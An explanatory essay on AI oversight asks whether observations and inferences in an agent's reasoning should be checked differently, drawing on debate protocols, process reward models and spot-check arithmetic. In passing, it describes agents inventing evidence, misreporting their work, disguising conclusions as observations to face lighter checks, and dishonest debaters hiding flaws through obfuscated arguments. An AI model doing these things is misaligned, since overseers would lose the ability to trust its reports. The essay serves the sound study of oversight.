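# Should overseers verify observational claims and inferential claims in AI reasoning differently?

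## What is the difference between reporting an observation and drawing an inference?

Many AI systems write out their work as they investigate a fault or research a question, so an overseer (the person or system that must decide whether to accept or reward the output) can read that work as well as the result. Some sentences report what the model read, saw, measured or did, and others state what it concluded. Anyone who designs oversight for such systems has to decide whether to check both kinds of sentence in the same way.

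Take an invented case. A server was slow overnight, and an engineer asks an AI agent, a model that can run commands and open files, to find out why. The agent writes:

- "The log shows 4,120 timeouts between 02:00 and 03:00."
- "They began after the 01:55 deployment."
- "So the deployment caused them."

(A timeout is a request that the server failed to answer in time. A deployment is the release of a new version of the software.)

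The engineer can check the count by searching the log for timeouts in that hour. To check the timing, she compares the time of the earliest timeout with the time of the release. She has to search outside the hour for this, because if the log also shows a run of timeouts at 01:40, the claim about timing is false even though the count is correct. But she can't learn from the log search whether the deployment caused the timeouts. To test that, she has to undo the deployment and check the log again. If the timeouts stop, the agent was probably right, but traffic can drop for unrelated reasons, so a careful engineer might restore the new version to see whether the timeouts return.

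### Kinds of claim

The sentence about the count is an *observational claim*, a statement of what the model read, saw, measured or did that someone can compare with a record. A *record* is a trace of what the model observed or did that the model did not write itself, such as a tool's output, a log, a source text or an image. The agent's own summary of the log is therefore not a record, even if it is accurate. The sentence about the cause is an *inferential claim*, which is supposed to follow from other claims, its *premises*, or be made likely by them. The sentence about timing is harder to classify, because the records contain both times but "after" requires comparing them. It counts as observational here because anyone with both records can determine whether it is true, though exactly where the line falls is disputed.

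Now suppose the agent adds, "This database driver times out after 30 seconds by default." This is a *recalled claim*, which the agent produced from what it learned in training rather than by reading it in the log or inferring it. Nothing in the task records it, so to check it the engineer must first find a source, such as the driver's manual.

Recalled claims deserve their own category because a failed search is weaker evidence against them. If the log is complete and contains no timeouts, the observational claim is false. But if the engineer looks through three pages of documentation and finds nothing about a 30-second default, she learns little, since the fact may be on a fourth page. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They collected language models' reasoning on general-knowledge questions and asked annotators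 to sort each step. An "attribution step" brings in knowledge that needs checking against an outside source, a "logical step" follows from earlier steps, and some steps do both. Of the 3,360 steps in their main set, 1,979 were attribution steps and 1,250 were logical ones. For each attribution step, they retrieved up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. In addition to labels for full support, partial support and contradiction, they needed an "unsupported" label for steps that the paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted.

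The distinction is much older than AI. About a quarter of the world's languages mark the source of a statement in their grammar. In Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, the verb "burned" takes one suffix if the speaker has direct evidence of the fire, another if the speaker inferred it from signs, and another if somebody told the speaker about it. Intelligence agencies require analysts to make a similar distinction. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to separate underlying information from assumptions and from judgments, which it defines as conclusions based on that information and those assumptions.

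An overseer can use labels such as "observation" and "inference" to decide where to check, but not to determine whether a claim is correct. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes labelling each claim in a software agent's long-term memory as an observation, an attributed report or a hypothesis, and adds that the label does not certify the claim as correct.

Records also have limits. For example, they hold the results an agent received but usually not how it interpreted them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates a database fault and gets back a line reporting two healthy nodes and a third with "no listener". The system saves that line. The agent then thinks it has found the proximate cause, which is an interpretation. The paper argues that nobody can reliably reconstruct such interpretations afterwards from the saved state alone. Two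 runs can make the same tool call for different reasons and leave identical traces.

The other limit is that a record can be wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and from then on always shows "no wind". A system that repeats this reading on a windy day reports its record accurately but tells its user something false about the wind. The same could happen to the engineer if the server's clock had drifted by ten minutes. Comparing a claim with a record can show that the two agree, but how strongly that agreement supports the claim depends on how reliable the instrument is.

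### Valid steps and true conclusions

Logicians call an inference *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines the term. A valid argument can still have false premises. For example, if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then it validly follows that all toasters are time-travel devices. A valid argument with true premises is *sound*, and only soundness guarantees a true conclusion.

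A chain of reasoning can go wrong in its observations or in its inferences, and the server example shows both. Suppose the company has a rule that a new release must come down if any hour of its first night has more than 1,000 timeouts. The agent reports 4,120 timeouts in one hour and concludes that the release must come down. This inference is valid, but the agent misread the log, which has 412 timeouts for that hour and fewer for every other hour. The rule doesn't apply, so the conclusion is false, and an overseer who checked only the inference would have approved it.

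Suppose the count and the timing are both right, but the agent doesn't know that a backup job starts at 02:00 every night and ties up the disk, or that the 01:55 deployment only changed the colour of a button. Every observational claim passes its check, but "so the deployment caused them" is still false. Searching for the 4,120 timeouts won't reveal the error.

Jacovi and colleagues give an example of a valid inference from a false premise. A model is asked whether California or Texas has more people. Its answer lists 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the annotators who judged logic were supposed to mark the comparison correct, because their instructions told them to take every stated fact as given. A separate task dealt with the facts.

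Bad arguments can have true conclusions, which complicates grading reasoning by its results. In an example much like one in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all popes live at the Vatican and John Paul II lived there, but it does not follow that he was a pope, because a gardener might live there too. Similarly, an agent could misread the log, reason badly from it, and still be right that the deployment was to blame. An overseer who looked only at the final answer would reward the misreading and the bad reasoning along with it.

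Validity is also too strict a standard for most of an agent's inferences. Even if the log is flawless, the fact that the timeouts began after the deployment makes it only somewhat likely that the deployment caused them. The definition of an inferential claim therefore has to include conclusions that the premises support but do not guarantee. Checking an inferential claim often means asking how strong that support is and what else would explain the same facts.

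AI systems make errors of both observation and inference when they diagnose faults. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran six open-source models through 48,000 simulated failures, built from the monitoring data of two cloud applications, and listed 16 ways the reasoning went wrong. Some are failures of observation, such as citing alerts or log entries that do not exist, or misreading what a metric measures. Others are failures of inference, such as placing a cause after its effect in time, or claiming a causal link that no evidence supports. When another model, GPT-5, labelled about 3,000 of the traces, the group of failures with the highest average frequency included both invented evidence and faulty inferences (unsupported causes and misordered events). The models were modest even at the time (the largest had 104 billion parameters), so the frequencies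 are a poor guide to current agents, but the list of failures should stay relevant for longer.

### Where the claims enter three oversight schemes

*Process supervision* means training or selecting a model by judging each step of its reasoning rather than only the final answer. People or programs such as proof checkers can judge the steps, but at scale the judge is usually a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to score the individual steps of another model's reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which the PRM takes the question and all the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. An observational claim is one more step in that input, which doesn't include the log unless a designer adds it. A PRM that reads only the agent's text might give a claim of 4,120 timeouts a low score for being implausible,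 but it cannot detect that the log has 412. Some designs also retrieve outside sources.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who may be a human or another model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tried both kinds of judge and, as its title suggests, got different results. In the theoretical versions, one debater splits a claim into sub-claims, the opponent picks one to contest, and this repeats until what remains is simple enough to judge directly. Observational claims are natural candidates for this final step because the judge can check them by looking, though it may not do so. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a looser format in which a critic may agree or disagree with a proposed answer. On code and logic problems, the critic improved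 the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's words as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize".

*Honesty training* rewards a model for saying what it has grounds to believe, including about its own conduct. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the agent's own picture of the world, given what it observes. Developers can seldom read that picture, so in practice they reward true answers, and they can do this directly only for facts that they can observe themselves. Observational claims are therefore the easy ones to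 reward. Under the definition, a football referee who makes a wrong call is still honest if his linesmen misled him, or if he falsely believes that his excellent linesmen took bribes. But the definition assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, so it does not cover an agent that reads 412 as 4,120.

### Three possible answers

An overseer could check both kinds of claim the same way, with one judge, human or machine, reading the agent's sentences in order and marking each as acceptable or not. Nobody would have to sort the claims first, and a false premise damages the answer as much as a bad inference does. This would be the sensible choice if one judge turned out to be about equally good at catching both. But the same doubt arises as with PRMs, because a judge who reads only the agent's sentences cannot see what is in the log.

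Or the overseer could check observational claims against the record, recalled claims against a source, and inferential claims with a judge or an experiment. *SAFE* (2026), a system for verifying answers that draw on several passages of text, works roughly like this. When a step reports a fact, it checks whether the passage contains the fact, whether the passage contradicts it, and whether the model has declared something missing that the passage contains. When a step is logical, it checks whether the calculation, comparison or inference holds. Jacovi and colleagues divided their human annotators' work the same way, on the grounds that close reading and following an argument can interfere with each other. This approach could also save effort if one kind of claim is much easier to check. But it requires sorting the claims, and models do not always write claims that can be sorted. *Seeing Is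 Not Knowing* (2026), which studied how language models infer mental states from young people's online conversations, found that the models often turned an observed event into a stronger psychological claim. In the engineer's case, the equivalent would be "The log shows that the deployment overloaded the database", which presents a conclusion as if it were an observation.

The most plausible remaining option is to sort claims by how much depends on them. ODNI's directive already leans this way for human analysts: they must state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin of an argument", and explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns a related idea into a rule of debate. In its example, a debater defends a claim that is true if most of the papers in a field support it. If she says that two thirds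 of them do, and the claim is false, then she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Those papers make up at least a quarter of the ones she cited, so an opponent who checks one of her citations at random has at least a one in four chance of catching a false one. The probability that ten independent picks would all miss is below 6 percent. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad one overturns the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rule lets him win instead by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

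Sorting claims by what depends on them is different from sorting them into observations and inferences. If the log has 4,090 timeouts rather than 4,120, the agent's count is wrong but its diagnosis is unaffected. If the first timeout came at 01:40, the diagnosis is seriously weakened. The number of timeouts and the time of the first one are both observational claims, and the engineer could check either in the same file.

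## Can the line between observation and inference be drawn reliably?

The engineer has to know which lines in a log record a timeout before she can count the timeouts. Suppose the server retries every request that times out and writes a line for each attempt. The agent's 4,120 lines could then come from 2,060 requests that each timed out twice, and she can't tell without knowing how the software logs retries. The count therefore depends on a belief about the software, even though it looks like a plain observation. If all observations depend on beliefs like this one, an overseer who wants to check observations and inferences differently may have only inferences to check.

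### What observers already assume

Philosophers call the influence of prior knowledge and theory on observation *theory-ladenness*. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that a layman cannot see what a physicist sees in an X-ray tube, because the physicist sees it in terms of circuit theory, thermodynamics and much else. Thomas Kuhn held in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that what people see depends partly on what earlier experience has taught them to see, so scientists who adopt a new theory come to see the world they study differently.

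Kuhn drew on experiments in psychology. Many arrangements of objects could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, and the brain settles on one by relying on prior assumptions. Perception would then be an inference from effects to causes. This is a worry for overseers because two checkers with different background beliefs could read the same log, report different things, and have no neutral way to settle who is right.

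Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, granted that perception involves inference but denied that people's theories therefore decide what they see. His main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The textbook explanation is that the visual system infers from background assumptions that the two figures are corners of solid objects at different distances, and corrects for the distance. Yet people who know that the lines are equal still see one as longer. So perception seems to use some background assumptions while ignoring most of what the perceiver believes. If that's right, two scientists with rival theories can see the same reading on a dial, and either of them can see that their favourite theory has made a false prediction.

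Fodor's defence covers only how things look, which he distinguished from what people come to believe using everything they know. For example, nobody familiar with the illusion believes that the lines differ in length. An agent's written sentence about a log is more like a belief than a perception. If a model already suspects that the deployment is at fault, that suspicion could affect how it describes the log, and Fodor's argument doesn't rule this out.

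Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, argued that perception is less rigid than Fodor supposed. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adjust in about a week, and are briefly disoriented again when they take the lenses off. Trained musicians hear a particular chord where others hear only a sound.

Churchland's other argument, which matters more here, is that even if everyone is born with the same fixed assumptions, those assumptions may be false. He imagined a community that believes heat is a fluid called caloric. When its members touch a simmering kettle, they all immediately report that it has a high caloric pressure, even though the theory built into their report is wrong.

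Fodor (1988) answered that people can still make enough observations unaffected by their perceptual biases to discover those biases and correct for them. For example, they can measure the two lines of the illusion with a ruler.

Churchland seems right that sharing assumptions doesn't make them neutral, so agreement among checkers cannot guarantee that a claim is true. But an overseer only needs to know whether another checker with the same record would reach the same verdict, and often one would. Even the caloric believers could agree about which of two kettles had the higher caloric pressure, and they would usually pick the hotter one.

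### Agreement as the test

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) used this kind of agreement to define an observation sentence. Such a sentence is true on some occasions and false on others, and speakers of the language agree outright on which it is when they witness the occasion. "It's raining" qualifies, but "Men are mortal" does not, because its truth doesn't change between occasions. In an earlier essay, Quine framed the test as a requirement that differences in past experience within the community should not change the verdict.

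The definition allows observation sentences to contain theoretical words. The word "water" appears in both everyday reports and theories about H2O, and Quine thought that reports could test theories only if the two shared some vocabulary. He also accepted that the boundary is vague. For example, someone who has always said "That's a swan" without hesitation may hesitate at a black one.

The line between observation and inference also depends on the community. Chemists in a laboratory can immediately agree that hydrogen sulfide is escaping, while a visitor might report only a smell of rotten eggs. If challenged, the chemists could usually fall back on a report that the visitor could confirm too. *Terminal obsession*, a philosophical study of how experience supports science, describes a similar operation as "winding back" a report to remove the influence of a particular theoretical term. Two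 engineers who disagree about retries can wind "4,120 timeouts" back to "4,120 lines that contain the word 'timeout'", agree on that, and then look up how the software logs retries.

This suggests defining a claim as observational, relative to a record, if checkers who have that record agree on the claim without further premises. This working definition needs two corrections.

Taken literally, "without further premises" excludes everything. Even the line count assumes that the search tool works. Instrument readings rest on premises too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* points out that a thermometer reading depends on theoretical claims that would undermine its use if they were false, even if the person reading it has never heard of them.

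In Fodor's account, working scientists speak of "observed" reaction times because they take the clock for granted in the experiment. If the clock might be broken, it is an open question whether they observed any reaction times. This suggests that the definition should allow premises that the checkers share and that nobody has reason to question in the present task. A claim can then lose its observational status during an investigation, as the agent's claim about timing would if the engineer found that the server's clock had drifted.

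The definition is also too broad. A conclusion that takes forty steps of algebra to derive from the numbers in a log needs no premise beyond the log and the algebra, but checkers can easily make a mistake in forty steps. The definition therefore has to include Quine's word "outright" again, meaning that checkers should be able to agree by looking, or by a simple operation such as a search or a count.

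With both repairs, the definition can sort claims that look like measurements. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, point out that nobody observes that lead melts at 327 °C, a statement the philosopher Ernest Nagel had offered as a law about observable things. Experimenters take a series of thermometer readings, which differ slightly even when the equipment works well, and estimate the melting point from the average. They assume, among other things, that small errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. No single reading has to match the average. Bogen and Woodward call the readings *data* and the melting point a *phenomenon*, which scientists infer from data. They thought debates about what an experimenter "really sees" were irrelevant, because the difficulty is in reliably inferring the melting point from the readings.

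Software has the same gap. Suppose an agent reports that the average response time in a log fell from 220 to 200 milliseconds after its fix. Anyone with the log can recompute the averages, so the claim is observational. "The fix made the service faster" is a claim about a phenomenon. To accept it, a checker needs premises about how much response times vary from hour to hour and whether traffic was the same before and after the fix.

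The evidence on how well people agree when they apply categories like these is indirect. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors independently sorted false or unsupported claims from agents' reports into eleven patterns, including misreported quantities and unsupported causal explanations. Their agreement averaged 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.655 to 0.934 across the patterns. These coders knew the material well and were sorting errors, so people sorting ordinary claims might do better or worse. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that such distinctions are arbitrary.

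### How courts and intelligence agencies handle the line

American courts have tried to enforce a line between fact and opinion. Under Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Need for Personal Knowledge*, a witness may testify to something only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The threshold is low, since the witness's own testimony can meet it and the committee's note on the rule accepts what a witness "thinks he knows from personal perception". Courts use the rule to check whether the witness had a chance to observe and did so, and they test the accuracy of the testimony in other ways. An overseer can check the same thing about an AI agent, and has an advantage over a court because a log of tool calls can show whether the agent opened a file, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's word.

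Rule 701, *Opinion Testimony by Lay Witnesses*, covers witnesses who are not testifying as experts. The older approach barred their opinions except when necessary. Rule 701 admits an opinion if it is rationally based on what the witness perceived, helps the court, and does not depend on specialised knowledge.

The committee that drafted the rule gave practical reasons for relaxing the ban. Witnesses often struggle to speak without stating opinions or conclusions, and judges had found "necessity" too elusive a standard for exceptions. The committee also thought a century of litigation over what counts as a "fact" in written pleadings had shown that no rule could settle the question in practice. A later note quotes a court's list of things that people cannot describe "factually in words apart from inferences", which includes a person's identity, how someone behaves, and distance.

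So the committee relied mostly on opposing lawyers. It expected detailed accounts to persuade more than broad assertions, and cross-examination to expose weak assertions. *§ 23.03 Opinion Rule*, a treatise's section on Rule 701, describes the result as a preference about the form of testimony. If a judge upholds an objection to "He was drunk", the lawyer can ask what the witness saw, and the witness can give the observations behind that conclusion, such as that the man was swaying and slurring his words.

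The committee did draw a firmer line between lay and expert testimony. In 2000 it added the condition about specialised knowledge, because lawyers could avoid the stricter rules for experts by presenting "an expert in lay witness clothing". *Lay and Expert Testimony* (Imwinkelried, 2025) still sets out grounds for blocking such attempts. The line can divide a single witness's testimony. A police officer may say as a lay witness that a defendant was acting suspiciously, but must qualify as an expert to say that the defendant's code words referred to drug quantities. A lay witness with some experience may say that a stain looked like blood, but not that bruising around the eyes indicates skull trauma.

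Under Rule 702, *Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, as amended in 2023, the party calling an expert must show the judge, before the jury hears the expert's opinion, that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an account of the change's origins, adds that judges must exclude an opinion that overstates what the method supports.

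Courts test claims differently depending mainly on whether they require specialist knowledge, rather than on whether they are observations or inferences. They let lawyers cross-examine witnesses on everyday inferences and the observations behind them, but specialist inferences must first pass a check of their method. A similar division could suit an overseer who can follow an agent's reading of a log but not the agent's statistical analysis.

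American intelligence agencies rely on the person making the claims to draw the line between observation and inference. Their directive on analytic standards, Directive 203, attaches different duties to underlying information and to judgments. It tells analysts to describe what affects the quality and credibility of their sources, such as how current the information is, whether the source had access to it, and possible deception. It requires them to express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments. A reader can then test the information by the quality of its source, and the judgment by whether the evidence warrants the stated confidence.

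"Underlying information" in this sense is relative to the analyst. If an informant reports that a factory has closed, the report counts as information for the analyst, even if the informant inferred the closure from dark windows. The directive's method also depends on authors labelling their own claims well, which AI models do not yet do. They score poorly at labelling the types of reasoning steps, and when they reason about images, they leave many visual premises undeclared.

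### A file that nobody looked for

Case n120 in Yang and colleagues' study falls on the line between observation and inference. A coding agent ran npm install, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project depends on. It then reported that the command had generated package-lock.json, which lists the exact versions installed. The record of the agent's actions showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded in the same directory, but nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

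The annotators accepted the claim because creating the file is a normal side effect of the command. The study's baseline, GPT-6 Astra with a simple request to find unfaithful claims, also accepted it. Yang and colleagues' detector, developed with the same model and a detailed list of error patterns, flagged the claim because no later step confirmed that the file existed.

Under the repaired definition, "the installation succeeded" is observational relative to the agent's record. "It generated the file" needs another premise, that a successful npm install writes this file. Developers who use npm every day share that premise and would agree on the claim at once, as the chemists agree about hydrogen sulfide, but someone who had never used npm could not. The claim is therefore an inference for programmers in general by Quine's negative test, and it depends on a recalled claim about npm. That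 premise usually holds, but a project's settings can turn the lock file off, so the gap the detector found was real, though small.

Whether the detector's flag was a mistake depends on the annotators' rule. They labelled a claim unfaithful only if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established, and they did not count a missing test as enough. If the rule had required someone to have checked the claim, the same flag would have been correct. A detector's false-alarm figures therefore depend partly on where the annotators draw the line.

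An overseer who still has access to the project doesn't have to decide how to classify the claim in advance. She can list the directory, and the claim is plainly observational relative to that listing. Yang and colleagues could not do this because they had only transcripts and could not restore the original environments. A relative definition is useful in practice because an overseer who asks which record would make a claim observational often learns what to check next.

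A relative, imprecise line is good enough for deciding how to check a claim. When a case is unclear, the overseer can treat the claim as an inference and write down the missing premise. If this is too strict, she wastes a little effort on a premise like the one about npm. If she instead treats an inference as an observation, she lets through a premise that nobody has examined. She would do this if she accepted "The log shows that the deployment overloaded the database" after finding only the timeouts.

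The line is less reliable when a model's reward depends on whether a sentence looks like an observation or an inference. A model that faces lighter checks on observations has an incentive to phrase its conclusions as observations, much as lawyers had an incentive to present experts as lay witnesses. The overseer then has to classify each claim by the premises needed to derive it from the record, regardless of how the model worded it.

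## How much does it cost to check each kind of claim?

The engineer can check the agent's count of timeouts in a few seconds, but testing whether the deployment caused them takes at least a night, because she has to wait until the same hours come around again. Observational claims often take less time and effort to check than inferential claims, as they do here, but there are too many exceptions for an overseer to rely on this pattern.

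Comparing a claim with a stored record is among the easiest ways to check it. If nobody stored the measurement, someone has to repeat it, which takes more work. Suppose the agent timed one request at 200 milliseconds. Response times vary, so a second request that takes 230 milliseconds doesn't refute the report, and the engineer may have to time hundreds of requests before she can say whether 200 was a plausible reading.

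Some observations can't be repeated. If the agent reports that the server had 40 megabytes of free memory at 02:10, and no program logged the memory, the engineer can't go back and measure it. She can search for traces, such as the errors that a server tends to write when it runs short of memory. But then she is inferring the observation from other records, and her check is only as reliable as that inference.

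The effort needed to check inferences varies just as much. Anyone can see at a glance that 412 is less than 1,000, so a rule about 1,000 timeouts doesn't apply. Forty steps of algebra take more time and care. If someone has written a proof in a formal language such as Lean, checking every step with a program takes very little effort, but a person still has to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the claim she cares about. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, formalized one of their theorems in Lean. The formal version used a slightly different procedure and different constants from the printed one, and they advised readers to trust the formal constants if in doubt.

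Causal claims are often the hardest to check, because testing one may require an experiment on a system that people are using. For example, an engineer may need to undo a deployment to test whether it caused a problem. If the deployment also closed a security hole, she may decide against the test because it would reopen the hole.

The number of claims matters as well as the time each takes to check. An agent working overnight could easily make 1,000 observations, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours. Computer scientists have worked out some conditions under which an overseer can check far fewer.

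### Reasoning as a computation that consults an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras model a reasoning task as a computation that follows fixed rules and sometimes queries an *oracle*, which returns an answer without showing how it got there. The oracle mainly stands for human judgement, but it also covers search results, camera or sensor readings, and the outputs of software tools. The rules can be instructions in ordinary language. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to search for studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires a query to the oracle.

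Oracle answers include inferences, such as a reviewer's judgement that a study is flawed, as well as observations, such as a sensor reading. Nobody can derive either kind from the rest of the written work, so an overseer who doubts an answer has to query the oracle again. The number of queries roughly measures how many look-ups and human judgements the overseer needs.

The *transcript* is the full written record of the computation, with an entry for every step, including each oracle answer. Their simplest debate protocol uses it as follows:

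1. One AI system, the proposer, writes out the whole transcript, ending with its answer.
2. A second system, the opponent, names one entry that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that one depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries. If the disputed entry applies a rule, she applies the rule herself. If it reports an oracle answer, she puts the same question to the oracle. The proposer wins if the entry is right, and the opponent wins if it is wrong.

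To apply the company's 1,000-timeout rule for new releases, the proposer writes a transcript that lists a count for each hour, compares each count with 1,000, and gives a verdict. If the transcript lists 4,120 for an hour when the log contains 412 timeouts, the opponent names that entry and the verifier searches one hour of the log. If the proposer lists 412 correctly but then writes that 412 is more than 1,000, the opponent names the comparison and the verifier doesn't need the log. In both cases the verifier checks only one entry, however many nights the transcript covers.

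The protocol works because an honest proposer's entries all pass, whichever one the opponent names. If the final answer is wrong, at least one entry must be wrong given the entries it depends on, and an honest opponent can find it by running the computation itself. The verifier therefore needs at most one oracle query, however long the task is.

She also has to read the location of the disputed entry, but this adds little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge must read when the task is a circuit of simple logic gates. With 1,000 gates, about 13 bits are enough: ten to identify the disputed gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs. With a million gates, the judge needs about 23. They also proved that if the answer depends on every one of 1,000 input bits, the judge must read at least ten bits in any debate.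 The bit count is a poor measure of human effort, though, because a single bit could be the verdict on a study that takes an afternoon to read.

In debate, the opponent does much of the checking, because it has to redo the whole computation. The 2023 protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the task itself, even against a dishonest rival with unlimited computing power. During training, the debaters predict what a human would say, and only the verifier's query goes to a person. Prediction may work for common human judgements, but no model can predict how many timeouts a particular log contains, so the opponent needs access to the record to dispute an observational claim.

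Human judgements also vary from person to person. In a second version of the protocol, the proposer attaches a probability to each judgement, for example that three quarters of raters would find a study flawed. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks a sample of raters and checks whether the share who find the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

If a small shift in the probabilities of the judgements can shift the probability of the final answer by up to *K* times as much, the number of queries this version needs grows with *K*². For a task of 1,000 steps, the protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below about 32, the square root of 1,000. The constants are also so large that, even when *K* is 1, the printed formula requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The theorem shows that the number of queries doesn't have to grow with the length of the task,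 but that number may still be too large to be practical.

### When there is no opponent

Overseers often have only one model's account. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved a limit on verification with a single untrusted prover. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are like coin flips, so knowing some of them doesn't help anyone work out the others. Some computations of *t* steps in this model can't be verified with a number of queries to the oracle that grows more slowly than *t*, even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if the prover has limited computing power.

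To see why the proof works, imagine a computation that asks an oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is even. If two oracles differ on just one answer, their correct outputs differ. A dishonest prover can lie about that answer and otherwise act exactly as an honest prover would with the other oracle. A verifier who checks only a few answers will probably miss the lie, and then she can't tell the two situations apart. So if she accepts the honest prover, she will usually accept the dishonest one too.

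This impossibility result covers computations in general, so it need not hold for every particular kind. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found a way around it for computations that are *ε-robust*, meaning the output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover first commits to its full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint, which stops it from changing the list later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, run on those answers, produces the claimed output. Finally, the verifier picks about 2/ε questions from the list at random and checks their answers by asking the oracle herself.

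If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that every random pick misses them is at most about 14 percent. Raising the number of picks to 3/ε reduces this to about 5 percent. A smaller fraction of false answers can't change the output, so missing them does no harm.

In this protocol, the proof covers every step of the inference, while the oracle answers get only a spot check. This is a good argument for checking observations and inferences separately when the reasoning between observations is an exact computation. But most of an agent's inferences, such as the one from timing to cause, aren't exact computations, so nobody can give this kind of proof for them.

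The prover must also commit to its list of answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could make those answers true and lie about the rest. Someone who spot-checks an agent's report should likewise get the finished report before choosing what to check.

Chen and colleagues also describe an oracle for which a single query is enough. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, any false set of answers that also follows one must differ from the true set almost everywhere, so one random query will nearly always expose it. A trusted party could encode a database this way, but human judgements don't naturally have this structure.

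### A thousand observations

Suppose an agent's conclusion rests on 1,000 reported observations, and the overseer wants a 95 percent chance of catching a false report if the conclusion is false. Assume for now that she makes no mistakes and that the agent's inference from the reports is correct.

Suppose a dishonest agent can flip the conclusion by falsifying one of 1,000 reports. A random sample of *n* reports has an *n* in 1,000 chance of including the false one, so the overseer has to check 950 reports to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

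If the agent has to falsify at least ten reports to flip the conclusion, a sample is much more likely to include a false one. The overseer now needs 258 checks if she samples without repeats, or 299 if she allows repeats.

If an honest opponent has already compared the reports with the records, it can point to a false report, and the overseer can confirm the error with a single check.

All three cases involve the same kind of claim, and each check takes the same effort. The cases differ in how much the conclusion depends on each report and whether someone can point to the false one. This supports sorting claims by what depends on them, at least when the overseer can't check everything. Li and colleagues' rule against overly sensitive arguments uses the same arithmetic.

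It's unclear how many real tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks are robust to future work. They use a legal contract as a motivating example, but the 2023 debate paper points out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A contract that one comma can ruin is an example of the case that needs 950 checks.

They suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against random mistakes, but less against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose three instruments make each of the 1,000 observations, and the agent reports all 3,000 readings. To flip a fragile conclusion, the agent now has to falsify two readings of the same observation. An overseer has to check about 2,330 readings at random to have a 95 percent chance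 of catching at least one false one. This is a smaller share than before but more than twice as many checks. A small number of spot checks is enough only if the conclusion depends on many observations together, so that no small group of them can overturn it.

The single check that debate offers depends on conditions that Chen and colleagues doubt overseers can count on, namely that the two AI systems have equal abilities or that one of them is truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, acknowledged that it relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This assumption seems reasonable for an observational claim when both debaters have the record, because the opponent can refute a false count by pointing to it, but the assumption is less safe for inferences.

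### Flaws that nobody can locate

An opponent can find a false observation by going through the records until one doesn't match. A long inference may contain an error that the opponent can't find with any feasible amount of work. In debates that break a question into sub-claims, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, so the argument must fail somewhere, but not know where. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

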